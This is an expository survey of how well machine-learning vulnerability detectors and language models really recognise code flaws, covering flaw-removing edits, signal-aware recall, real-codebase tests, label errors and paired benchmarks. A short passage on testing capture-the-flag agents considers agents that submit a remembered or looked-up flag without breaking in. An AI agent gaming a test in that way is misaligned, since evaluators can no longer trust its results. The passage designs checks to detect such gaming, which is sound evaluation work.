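The CodeBERT model that scored 98.5% on cleaned Juliet files may have learned to find flaws or to match near-copies to their labels. An experiment can help distinguish the two. If a detector classifies code as "vulnerable" because of a flaw, removing the flaw should change its prediction to "safe", and edits that leave the flaw in place should not change the prediction.

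### One flaw and four edits

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, built a framework called VIPer that makes such edits automatically. One of their examples from SARD comes down to three lines:

```c
int source[10] = {0};
int *data = alloca(10);
memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));
```

`alloca` reserves memory on the stack and `memcpy` does the copying, but otherwise this is the mistake from the earlier Juliet example, with 40 bytes going into a space of ten. The flaw is a relation between two numbers: the space reserved is smaller than the amount copied. VIPer turns the program into a graph of statements and the dependencies between them, traces the copy back to the line that reserved the memory, and compares the two numbers. Then it changes one of them:

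| Edit | Bytes reserved | Bytes copied | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | Vulnerable |
| Reserve one byte less | 9 | 40 | Vulnerable |
| Copy one byte more | 10 | 41 | Vulnerable |
| Reserve enough space | 40 | 40 | Safe |
| Copy only what fits | 10 | 10 | Safe |

Das and colleagues call an edit feature-preserving if it leaves the flaw in place and feature-eliminating if it removes the flaw. A feature-preserving edit may still change what the program does. *CodeMorph* (2025), a paper on rewriting benchmark code, uses stricter edits, which leave the program's behaviour the same for every input. Shrinking the buffer by a byte doesn't meet that standard, but the code still overflows, so a detector should still flag it.

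The last edit in the table makes the code safe but useless, because it copies only two and a half of the ten integers. Reserving `10 * sizeof(int)` bytes is a proper fix, and SARD's corrected version of this program uses it.

### How the experiment worked

Das and colleagues chose SARD because, unlike the other datasets they looked at, it has comments showing where each flaw is and how to fix it. They used a curated version with 22,080 C and C++ files and focused on the ten most common classes of weakness, which appear in 6,525 of them. Most of these classes involve reading or writing outside a buffer. Two others are double free, where a program releases the same memory twice, and use after free, where it keeps using memory it has released. The researchers wrote ten detection rules, each with its own edits. They also checked 363 of the files by hand to see whether the rules had found the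 right flaws, the preserving edits had kept them and the eliminating edits had removed them.

They then tested five detectors. DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA learn from program graphs, and DeepDFA uses only data flow. LineVul and SySeVR learn from token sequences. LineVul takes in a function's raw text, while SySeVR first extracts the statements connected to a risky operation and replaces names with neutral symbols.

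All five detectors were trained on the same 366,419 functions from SARD, so the results could differ for versions trained on other code. The edited programs also came from SARD, and the paper mentions no held-out portion, so the detectors had probably seen the originals during training.

### Results for each detector

These percentages are simple averages of the paper's results for each rule. A perfect detector would have zero in both columns.

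| Detector | Changed its answer after a preserving edit | Still answered "vulnerable" after an eliminating edit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 1.4% | 72% |
| ReVeal | 1.3% | 90% |
| DeepDFA | 2.4% | 89% |
| LineVul | 0% | 100% |
| SySeVR | 6.2% | 70% |
| Average | about 2% | about 84% |

A program that prints "vulnerable" for every input would get exactly LineVul's scores. Yet if only the preserving edits had been run, these detectors would have seemed very robust, and LineVul the most robust of them. Both kinds of edit change little more than a number in the code, so a detector that ignores the number will keep its answer after either kind.

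Eliminating edits can also mislead if nobody checks them against preserving ones. On double frees, SySeVR changed its answer after 92% of the eliminating edits but also after 36% of the preserving edits, so it was partly just unstable on this class. For one rule, about calls to risky input functions such as `fgets`, Das and colleagues had no preserving edits because they found no other function they could swap in. DeepWukong and SySeVR changed their answer every time the flaw was removed under this rule, but we can't tell whether they recognised the repair or would have reacted to any change. Excluding this rule raises the average failure rate on eliminating edits from 84% to 87%.

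The paper also reports a combined "satisfaction rate", the share of all edits, preserving and eliminating, that got the right response. This rate is a poor guide. DeepWukong averaged 88% on buffer overflows, but it responded correctly to fewer than half of the eliminating edits for every type of overflow. The preserving edits, which are easy to get right, must have far outnumbered the eliminating ones.

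### Names and dead branches

LineVul probably got this result because it relied on function names. When Das and colleagues replaced the names in the code with neutral symbols, LineVul's precision fell by 68% while its recall barely changed, which means it began to flag safe functions. A detector that used the word "good" in function names to recognize safe code would make the same errors. VIPer's eliminating edits change the code around the flaw but leave names like `CWE131_bad` alone, so such a detector would still label the code vulnerable.

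The graph-based detectors needed a different test, because DeepWukong and ReVeal already replace names with symbols. Das and colleagues added one line to the start of every function, either an empty print statement or `if(0==1) return;`, whose condition is never true. Neither line affects a flaw further down. The dead condition cut DeepWukong's recall by 29% and ReVeal's by 21%. The print statement cut ReVeal's recall by 18% but DeepWukong's by less than 1%. Neither line had much effect on DeepDFA, because neither changes the flow of data.

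The 2% figure shows only that the detectors seldom react when a number changes by one. It is not a general measure of robustness to harmless edits, because two of the detectors reacted far more to a line that does nothing.

Das and colleagues trace the effect of the dead condition to how flaws are fixed in SARD. In 326 files, the fix wraps the dangerous call in a condition such as `if(5!=5)`, so it never runs. A detector trained on these files can learn that a dead condition means "fixed", and then label a flawed function as safe because it contains one. Renaming does not remove this cue or Juliet's telltale patterns. SARD's fixes may not fully explain the effect, though, because the researchers saw a similar one on ReVeal with real functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects.

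### Deleting code until the answer changes

A group at IBM had found much the same problem several years earlier by deleting code. They took a flawed function that the model had correctly flagged and removed pieces of it as long as the model still classified it as vulnerable. When they couldn't remove anything more without changing the classification, they checked whether the flaw was still there. The technique, delta debugging, comes from work on Mozilla's web browser, where programmers used it to shrink long crash reports to the part that caused the crash.

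Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, turn the outcome into a score called signal-aware recall. Ordinary recall is TP / (TP + FN), with TP for true positives and FN for false negatives. Signal-aware recall is

TP′ / (TP + FN)

where TP′ counts only the catches whose smallest version still contains the flaw. It can therefore never be higher than ordinary recall.

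A graph-based model trained on Juliet had a recall of 99.9% and a signal-aware recall of 12.8%. Out of 1,000 flawed functions, it would detect 999, but the flaw would remain after the deletions in only 128 of them. In one of the paper's examples, the original function overflows a buffer with `memcpy`. The reduced version keeps the function's name, which ends in "bad", but no longer contains the word `memcpy`. The model still labels it buggy, even though it copies nothing.

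The 12.8% comes from a strict check that uses a static analyser called Infer to test whether the reduced code still has the flaw. The group's original method sometimes fell back on matching lines, which counts a flaw as present if part of the flawed line remains. With this lenient check, the same model gets 48.4%. *Incorporating Signal Awareness in Source Code Modeling*, a later IBM article, also reports values below or near 50% for models with ordinary recall in the high 90s. The lenient check overcounts in cases like the missing `memcpy`, so the strict figure is probably closer to the truth for Juliet.

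Suneja and colleagues then added simplified programs to the training data, some with the original flaw and some with no flaw. Signal-aware recall rose from 12.8% to 61.8%, while F1 stayed at 99.9%. Two models with the same F1 can therefore differ almost fivefold in how often their answers depend on the flaw.

### Changing the style of real code

Cues of this kind also occur outside synthetic suites. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) used Big-Vul, a dataset of 26,635 vulnerable functions and 352,606 others from real projects. Projects differ in how they format code, name variables and organise control flow. If vulnerable functions come more often from some projects than others, a detector can use these differences to predict the label.

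For example, LineVul correctly flagged a function from the PHP language, but gave the most weight to a line that sets up a table of decimal numbers, which had nothing to do with the flaw. The tokens it focused on, `float` and pairs of curly brackets, appeared together in 198 vulnerable training functions and only 67 non-vulnerable ones. After the researchers reformatted the function and wrote some of its numbers in a more roundabout way, LineVul classified it as not vulnerable.

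They then edited the whole test set and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe ones cleared. Random guessing scores 50%. CodeT5+ is a language model for code that they trained as a detector.

| Test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 63.6% |
| Reformatted, four common styles | 59.0–59.2% | 57.7–59.0% | 63.4–63.6% |
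| Reformatted, with variables renamed and comments removed | 50.7% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| Obfuscated | 53.6% | 52.1% | 50.5% |

Spaces and line breaks almost never affect whether C code is vulnerable, yet changing them removed most of the two leading models' advantage over random guessing. Renaming also lowered scores, but some of that loss may come from removing useful information, since programmers choose names deliberately and a name can help a reader spot a mistake.

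To get one figure from all these versions, Imgrund and colleagues borrowed a formula from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from mere correlations. They treat a function as having a part C that determines whether it is vulnerable and a set of incidental features A, such as its style. They then average the prediction over different versions of those features:

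P(Y | do(C)) ≈ Σₐ P(Y | C, A = a) P(a)

Y is the label, and "do" means the researcher intervenes on the code instead of only observing it. Each edited version *a* gets a weight P(a) based on the probability a language model assigns to its text, so strange-looking code counts for less. With these weights, CodeT5+ scores 59.1%, LineVul 58.7% and ReVeal 64.2%, which puts ReVeal first even though it had looked about 30 points worse than the other two.

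### Is edited code a fair test?

A detector could fail on edited code simply because its training data contained no similar code. The experiments would then show that detectors handle unfamiliar code badly, which is a different weakness from relying on a cue.

*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against this explanation for the effect of renaming. The researchers gave variables in vulnerable functions names that were common in the safe training functions, and did the reverse for safe functions. On Big-Vul, this lowered a CodeBERT detector's F1 from 0.36 to 0.21, while random renaming lowered it only to 0.32. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, names from the training data should have done less harm than random ones, but they did more.

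Adding dead code, meaning blocks that never run, gave the same result. Random dead code lowered F1 from 0.36 to 0.35, but dead code with calls typical of the opposite label lowered it to 0.10.

A detector fails on VIPer's eliminating edits by keeping its answer the same, so here the objection would have to be that unfamiliar code makes a detector answer "vulnerable". The three graph-based detectors show little sign of that. When Das and colleagues added their irrelevant lines to safe functions as well as flawed ones, precision fell by less than 4%, so these detectors seldom raised new false alarms. LineVul may well answer "vulnerable" by default, given its results when names disappeared from the code.

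The edited code is not always unfamiliar, either. In the three-line example, the edit that reserves enough space reproduces the fix from SARD's own safe version, which was probably in the training data. For this type of flaw, ReVeal, DeepDFA, LineVul and SySeVR never changed their answers after either of the edits that remove the flaw, which is hard to attribute to unfamiliar code.

Imgrund and colleagues also compared their estimates with scores on unedited code. They trained three versions of LineVul, on the original code, on code split into tokens and on uniformly formatted code. Their estimates, which were weighted averages over edited code, were 58.7%, 65.0% and 67.5%. On functions from Chromium and Debian that none of the versions had trained on, the scores were 50%, 55% and 64%. The order is the same in both cases, although three versions are a small sample.

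I give the objection more weight for signal-aware recall, which is measured by searching for the smallest piece of code that the model still labels "vulnerable". The result can be a fragment that nobody would write, so the very low figure for Juliet may partly reflect how the model handles such fragments.

The experiments show that the flaw was not necessary for most of the detectors' answers, so the original scores are not evidence that the detectors recognised it. A detector may still be able to recognise flaws, because it might have learned both the flaw and the cue and answer "vulnerable" if either is present. Such a detector would fail every test that removed the flaw but left the cue, and might still detect flaws in code without the cue.

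### Trying the method on language models and agents

Language models fine-tuned as vulnerability detectors show a similar gap between the two kinds of edit. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that altering the test code lowered F1 by a modest 3.9 to 7.2 points in models trained without written reasoning, but that the same models raised very many false alarms on patched code. Training with written reasoning made the models considerably more robust.

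A general model also produces an explanation that researchers can check. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, to judge real code and name the root cause of any flaw. GPT-5 compared the explanations with verified ones, and 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. The true share may be slightly lower, because people who checked a sample disagreed with 9% of the mismatches GPT-5 reported.

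In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable, but its explanation identified a harmless `sprintf` call as the flaw and described the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice". An eliminating edit that repaired `strncpy` and left `sprintf` unchanged would test whether this explanation reflects how the model decides. If the model's answer did depend on `sprintf`, it would still be "vulnerable" after the edit.

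An evaluator could test a current model on four versions of each function: the original, one with a harmless edit, one with the flaw removed, and one with both changes. Each version should be run several times in separate sessions, because the model's answers can vary. The evaluator can then measure how much more often the model answers "vulnerable" when the flaw is present, with and without the harmless edit. *CodeMorph* uses a language model to make 26 kinds of behaviour-preserving edit, so producing the harmless edits needn't take much human work. Removing a flaw from real software is harder, because the code may contain other flaws that nobody has found. If a working attack exists, the evaluator can at least confirm that it succeeds before the flaw is removed and fails afterwards. Code from before and after real security fixes can also be used for this test, although a fix often changes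 other things too.

The same idea works for an agent in a capture-the-flag task. The evaluator could repair the weakness and leave everything else alone, including the task description and file names. An agent that still submits the right flag has found another way in or got the flag from somewhere else, and the evaluator should be able to tell which from the record of its commands. Replacing the flag with a new one takes even less work and leaves the weakness in place. An agent that breaks into the target will submit the new flag, while one that remembers or looks up a published solution may submit the old one. An agent with a published solution could still follow its steps to the new flag, though, so a full test would also need to change the weakness so that those steps fail but the task stays about as hard.

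## Detectors moved from benchmark samples to whole codebases

Editing a program one number at a time shows what a detector reacts to. A simpler check is to run the detector on real software and compare its score with the published one. The score is usually much lower. But real software differs from a benchmark in several ways at once, so the drop alone doesn't show that the detector relied on a shortcut.

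### First tests on real projects

In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues ran four detectors, with published accuracies of up to 95%, on functions from real projects. They built one test set from past security fixes in the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel, and used an existing one from FFmpeg and QEMU. F1 fell by 73% on average. Even after they retrained the detectors on real code, F1 was still 54% below the published figures.

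VulDeePecker, trained on SARD and reported vulnerabilities, fell from an F1 of 85.4% to 12.2% when tested on Chromium and Debian. A detector trained on Juliet fell from 84% to 11.2%.

The researchers traced part of the fall to duplicates. After one detector's preprocessing, 69% of the Juliet samples were duplicates, while the two real datasets had under 1% duplicates before any preprocessing. They also found detectors relying on irrelevant details such as variable and function names. In one function that a detector correctly flagged, the lines that most influenced its prediction were the argument list and the start of a `switch` statement, but the flaw was in the `sprintf` calls further down.

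Synthetic training data can't be the only cause, though. The fourth detector, Devign, was trained only on real code from FFmpeg and QEMU, and its F1 still fell from a published 73.3% to 16.7% on code from Chromium and Debian. Only about 9% of the functions in the Chromium and Debian set are vulnerable, compared with 45% in Devign's training data. At those rates, a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 17% on the Chromium and Debian set and 62% on Devign's data.

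### Ten complete codebases

Both test sets collected their functions through selected code changes, such as security fixes. Someone who scans a project runs the detector on all of its code. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, built a test called Real-Vul to reproduce that situation. (The lead author is a different Chakraborty, at the University of Waterloo.)

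The researchers chose the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in Big-Vul, including Chromium, Linux and OpenSSL. They sorted the flawed functions by fix date and kept the latest fifth for testing. They took a snapshot of each project from just after the last fix and extracted every other function in it. They call these functions "uncertain" because some may contain undiscovered flaws. The test set has 1,110 flawed functions and 913,249 uncertain ones, or about one known flawed function in every 824.

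The researchers first reproduced the results of four detectors on their original datasets, then ran them on Real-Vul:

| Detector | Original dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | SARD | 87% → 1% | 98% → 87% | 93% → 2% |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | 96% → 1% | 84% → 90% | 90% → 2% |
| ReVeal | Chromium and Debian | 29% → 10% | 59% → 80% | 38% → 17% |
| IVDetect | Several real projects | 39% → 2% | 63% → 84% | 24% → 2% |

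IVDetect's original F1 is probably a mistake, since a precision of 39% and a recall of 63% give 48%.

The two scores in the first row come from different versions of DeepWukong. The 93% is for a version trained on SARD, which is synthetic code. The 2% is for a version the Waterloo researchers retrained on real code from Big-Vul, so that it would be on equal terms with the other detectors in the Real-Vul test. The study therefore didn't measure how a SARD-trained detector does on a whole codebase.

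Recall held up well, and almost all of the decline was in precision. LineVul caught about 1,000 of the 1,110 flaws but also flagged 114,629 other functions. Some of those functions may contain undiscovered flaws, but half of LineVul's warnings would be right only if the ten projects had about 57,000 such flaws.

Retraining on the older part of Real-Vul gave mixed results. When trained on the natural mix of functions, DeepWukong and LineVul reached 99% accuracy by labeling almost every function safe. When trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, ReVeal's F1 recovered to 36%, close to its original 38%. LineVul's F1 reached 20%, and DeepWukong's stayed at 2%.

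### Precision when flaws are rare

Precision depends on the test as well as the detector. Let *π* be the share of functions that are flawed, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Take a detector that catches 99% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and run it on 100,000 functions:

| Share flawed | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision |
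|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 5.8%, as in Big-Vul | 5,742 | 942 | 86% |
| 0.12%, as in Real-Vul | 119 | 999 | 11% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the last row, nine out of ten warnings are false only because flaws are so rare. LineVul had similar results after retraining on balanced data, with 99% recall and 11% precision, though the same model would have looked almost perfect on a balanced test.

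Rarity explains only part of the original LineVul's fall in precision. Its precision and recall on Big-Vul imply a false positive rate of about 0.2%. If its recall and false positive rate had stayed the same on Real-Vul, rarity alone would have cut its precision from 96% to about 32%. Its actual precision was about 1%, because it wrongly flagged 12.6% of the non-vulnerable functions, nearly sixty times the Big-Vul rate.

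This split depends on the number of functions in the test, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its text gives 1.68 million functions across training and testing, but its table of projects adds up to about 271,000. The larger figure roughly fits LineVul's reported accuracy. If the smaller figure is right, flaws were less rare and LineVul's own errors explain more of the fall.

### Other reasons for a fall

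A shortcut is one explanation for those extra errors, but there are others, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Why the score falls | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The cue is missing or no longer predicts the label | Remove the cue and change nothing else |
| Rarer flaws | The same false positive rate produces more false alarms per flaw | Compare recall and false positive rates instead of precision |
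| New projects | Names, libraries and habits are unfamiliar | Hold out whole projects from the same dataset |
| Harder code | The flaw takes more reasoning to find | Simplify the code but keep the flaw |
| Wrong labels | Correct answers count as errors | Have experts recheck the labels |

Detectors can perform much worse on projects they weren't trained on. *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which F1 was 49% on projects the models had trained on and 9.4% on unseen ones. But LineVul had trained on Big-Vul, which includes all ten Real-Vul projects and probably many of the test's flawed functions, and that may be why its recall went up. It had seen little ordinary code, because Big-Vul takes its safe functions from files that a security fix touched.

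Detectors also fail partly because the code is harder. *It Only Gets Worse* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-tested seven detectors, including LineVul, DeepWukong and SySeVR, and found that they had limited ability to detect real vulnerabilities. The researchers compared over 500 samples by hand and identified features that seemed to make detection harder, such as calls to functions defined elsewhere and values that reach a variable indirectly. Changing just one of these features raised recall for all seven.

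The Waterloo researchers also ran their experiment in reverse, training DeepWukong on Real-Vul and testing it on SARD, where it got an F1 of 84%. This version can't have learned cues that exist only in SARD, so much of a high SARD score may come from SARD's flaws being easier to find and far more common. The results on edited code are better evidence that SARD-trained detectors take shortcuts.

The Real-Vul results also provide some evidence of shortcuts. When the researchers added code that never runs to the vulnerable functions in the training data, LineVul's F1 rose from 20% to 46%, while the graph-based detectors gained between 2 and 10 points. The researchers interpret this as LineVul having depended too much on particular words. The results are consistent with that explanation, but more varied training data could also help a detector that used no shortcut.

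### Wrong labels in real code

Juliet's labels are correct by design, but real code has to be labelled after it is written. Researchers usually find a commit (a recorded set of code changes) that fixed a vulnerability and label every function it changed as vulnerable. But programmers often rename a variable or tidy up a neighbouring function in the same commit.

Croft and colleagues checked by hand 70 functions labeled vulnerable from each of four datasets. They found no wrong labels in Juliet, but 20% were wrong in Devign's dataset, 46% in Big-Vul and 71% in D2A, which relies on static analysis warnings. They counted a label as right if the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, without checking whether anyone could exploit the flaw. When they corrected the labels and rescored their detectors, precision fell by 29% on Devign's data, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A.

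Label errors in Big-Vul limit the F1 score a detector can reach by finding real flaws. Only 54% of the functions labelled vulnerable are actually flawed, so a perfect detector would flag only that share of them. Even if all its warnings counted as correct, its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.54 / 1.54 = 70%. The 54% comes from a small sample, but even at the top of the margin of error, 64%, the limit is only 78%. LineVul scored 90%. To exceed the limit, a detector must also flag functions mislabelled as vulnerable, so LineVul must have picked up on something other than the flaws. Its high score on Big-Vul is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than its low score on Real-Vul.

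Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from Big-Vul and probably inherits many of these errors. About 57% of those functions come from Chromium, and Croft and colleagues found that Big-Vul links most Chromium vulnerability reports to the wrong code.

### Judging a function without its context

Even a correct label may be impossible to predict from the function alone. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviewed 81 papers from leading venues and found that in 88% of them, detectors classified single functions. The researchers then spent over 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, Devign's dataset and DiverseVul. Only 151 were actually vulnerable, and confirming each one required information from outside the function.

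One example is a function from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that divides by a number called `num_splits` and crashes if that number is zero. Whether the function is vulnerable depends on its callers, as with `greet`. In most of the other cases, the answer also depended on the function's arguments or on another function it called.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a plausible program in which each would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82. The correct label for those functions could therefore be either secure or vulnerable, depending on the rest of the program.

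A detector can score well on some datasets using word counts alone. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word appeared in a function, not the order of the words. Training took 30 minutes on a laptop, and the classifier reached an F1 of 86% on Big-Vul, where the best published detector had 96%. On DiverseVul it scored 11%, against 48% for the best detector, so some datasets offer far fewer easy cues than others. Its 62% on Devign's data means little, since flagging every function as vulnerable would score 65%.

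They conclude that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores. This slightly overstates the case, because a reader who can't be certain can still make a good guess. For example, a division with no check for zero is more suspicious than one with a check, whatever the callers do. But such guesses are unlikely to be right 90% of the time.

A low score on a function-level test may therefore understate the system's ability, and a high one is suspicious. More context helps. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that adding information from related functions raised the best accuracy on PrimeVul from 55.2% to 67.8%. With newer general models, *Antaeus* (2026) found more flaws by supplying organised information about the whole repository than by asking them to judge each function alone. Yet function-level tests still dominate the research that *When Labels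 Are Scarce* (2026) surveys, and *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) still treats missing context as a limit on what function-level scores can show.

Risse and colleagues suggest letting detectors abstain or giving them the whole repository. A stronger option is to ask detectors for a test case that triggers the flaw in the real program, because a working test case removes the need to guess what the function's callers might do.

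### Smaller falls with better data

If poor training data causes much of the problem, better data should reduce it, so Safdar and colleagues built VulGate, a dataset of 236,663 functions from 792 projects. It has roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions and covers flaws reported up to May 2025. They merged older datasets, removed duplicates and mislabelled samples, and had security experts check subsets by hand. They also included many "hard negatives", safe functions that are nearly identical to vulnerable ones. A pair may differ only in using `strncpy` instead of `strcpy`, so a detector can't tell them apart by general coding style.

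They trained CodeBERT and a similar model, UniXcoder-Base-Nine, on VulGate and tested both on three sets that they had kept out of training. Precision and recall here are UniXcoder's:

| Test set | Flawed / safe functions | CodeBERT F1 | UniXcoder F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 7,422 / 7,164 | 87.0% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 91.3% |
| Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 | 78 / 1,805 | 75.3% | 76.4% | 93.7% | 64.1% |
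| Code written by Claude | 150 / 150 | 17.3% | 64.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% |

Safdar and colleagues describe a drop of only 4 to 6% on PrimeVul, compared with more than 40 points in earlier work. But UniXcoder's starting score of 94.7% seems to come from a version trained on Big-Vul, and its lower score of 89.1% from a version trained on VulGate, so the difference doesn't measure how much a single model's score drops on new data.

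The test's other weakness is that about half of its functions were vulnerable, compared with only about 3% in the full PrimeVul dataset. UniXcoder's results imply that it wrongly flagged 14% of the safe functions. If it kept the same recall and false positive rate on a set with 3% vulnerable functions, its precision would be about 17% and its F1 about 28%. Earlier detectors had scored about 21%, so much of the apparent progress may come from the easier mix of functions.

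The Linux result is more encouraging. Only 4% of those functions are flawed, and UniXcoder caught about 50 of the 78 flaws while raising three or four false alarms. The sample is small, and the training data very likely included older Linux code, but the detector clearly did much better than guessing on recent, fairly rare flaws.

A second paper, *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025), changed the training data and introduced a more carefully checked test, BenchVul. It has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions for each of 25 dangerous classes of weakness. Reviewers kept functions that someone could judge without outside context, and found 92% of the samples correct on all their criteria. UniXcoder trained on Big-Vul scored 0.776 on Big-Vul's own test data and 0.519 on BenchVul, barely above guessing. The rarity of vulnerable functions can't explain this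 drop, because they make up half of BenchVul, and wrong test labels can explain little of it. Possible causes include shortcuts, Big-Vul's faulty training labels and the different mix of weaknesses.

The researchers then trained the model on TitanVul, a set of 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes that language models had screened for real security repairs. Its score on BenchVul rose to 0.767, even though it scored only 0.584 on TitanVul's own test data. Anyone choosing between the two training sets by their own test scores would have picked Big-Vul, which produced the lower BenchVul score.

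Adding synthetic examples raised the BenchVul score again, to 0.874. This gain needs more caution because the same generator also wrote some of BenchVul's test functions, for classes of weakness with too few real examples. Li and colleagues made sure no function appeared in both the training and test sets, but the generator could still have left the same patterns in each. Scoring the model only on the BenchVul functions from real projects would show how much of the gain remains.

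## Language models asked to tell a flawed function from its fix

General language models have had less chance than the detectors to learn the quirks of any one suite. Researchers can test these models by showing them a real function before and after a security fix. Both versions usually have the same names and coding style, so a model can't use most of the cues that misled the detectors to tell them apart.

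### Paired benchmarks

PrimeVul introduced this kind of paired test, in which a model earns credit only if it judges both the flawed function and its fix correctly. VulnPatchPairs, PairVul and JitVul also take their pairs from security fixes. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, which contains a small number of hand-picked pairs from real and synthetic code.

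Published scores on these benchmarks are hard to compare because each paper has its own prompts and scoring rules. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) therefore ran 68 models under one protocol. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on all five benchmarks and on a sixth set they had pooled from several sources. They tested the other 61, all open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on only the pooled set. They prompted each model for a verdict on the first line, followed by a short justification. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

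The results below are for 1,000 pairs from the pooled set. For half of them, someone had confirmed the flaw by running the code. The labels for the other half are based only on the fixing commit, so some may be wrong.

### A model that flags at a fixed rate

A pair has four possible outcomes. The model can get both versions right, flag both, clear both, or reverse them by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one. The net score is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs. The subtraction corrects for luck, because a model that guesses will, on average, reverse as many pairs as it gets right.

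Suppose a model flags every function with probability *p*, whatever the code contains. It flags both versions of a pair with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². The chance that it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one is p(1 − p), and the chance that it does the reverse is the same. Its net score is therefore zero for every *p*.

Its F1 is not zero. Out of *n* pairs, it catches pn flaws, raises pn false alarms and misses (1 − p)n flaws, so

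F1 = 2pn / (2pn + pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

If p = 0.8, F1 is 1.6 / 2.6 = 0.615. GPT-5.2 flagged 88.4% of the functions in the pooled set, so the table also gives the fixed-rate model at that rate:

| | Formula | p = 0.8 | p = 0.884 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | p(1 − p) | 16.0% | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| Both flagged | p² | 64.0% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| Both cleared | (1 − p)² | 4.0% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
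| Reversed | p(1 − p) | 16.0% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Net score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.092 |
| F1 | 2p / (1 + 2p) | 0.615 | 0.639 | 0.672 |

GPT-5.2's F1 of 0.672 is barely above the 0.667 that a program would get by flagging everything. Its share of correct pairs is also barely higher than the fixed-rate model's. The main difference is that GPT-5.2 has far fewer reversed pairs. It gave the two versions different answers in only 13% of pairs, but about 85% of those were the right way round, so it could recognise a small number of fixes.

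The same algebra gives the F1 of any model with flag rate *p* and net score *s* on paired data:

F1 = (2p + s) / (1 + 2p)

At GPT-5.2's flag rate, raising the net score by 0.1 would add less than 0.04 to F1, while a model with no skill can add 0.17 to its F1 by flagging every function instead of half of them.

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that function-level scores measure how often a model flags code more than they measure the model itself. This is right for F1, the function-level score they report, but not for accuracy. On paired data, accuracy is (1 + s) / 2, where s is the net score, so it depends only on the net score. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 54.6%, a weak result on a test where guessing gets 50%.

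The net score also follows from the earlier formula for inflated scores, P = c + (1 − c)q. Guesses on paired data are right half the time at any flag rate, so q = 0.5 and *c* = 2P − 1, which is the net score. GPT-5.2's results match those expected from a model that could judge 9% of the functions and guessed on the rest.

### Results for the 68 models

These are the seven models that took all six benchmarks, with their results on the pooled set:

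| Model | F1 | Both flagged | Correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 0.158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.661 | 67.0% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.524 | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 0.068 |
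| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.608 | 67.4% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 0.026 |

GPT-5.2 had or tied for the highest F1 on five of the six benchmarks, but it never ranked above fifth by share of correct pairs. Across the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions. F1's correlation with the share of correct pairs was only +0.16, with a margin of error that included zero.

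Of the 68 models, 37 had net scores too close to zero to distinguish from the fixed-rate model's, and all 37 were open models. The seven models in the table scored above zero, though DeepSeek-V3.2 was only slightly above.

The share of correct pairs can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also got almost six times as many backwards, calling the flawed function safe and the fix flawed. When it gave different answers for the two functions, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 90% for Opus.

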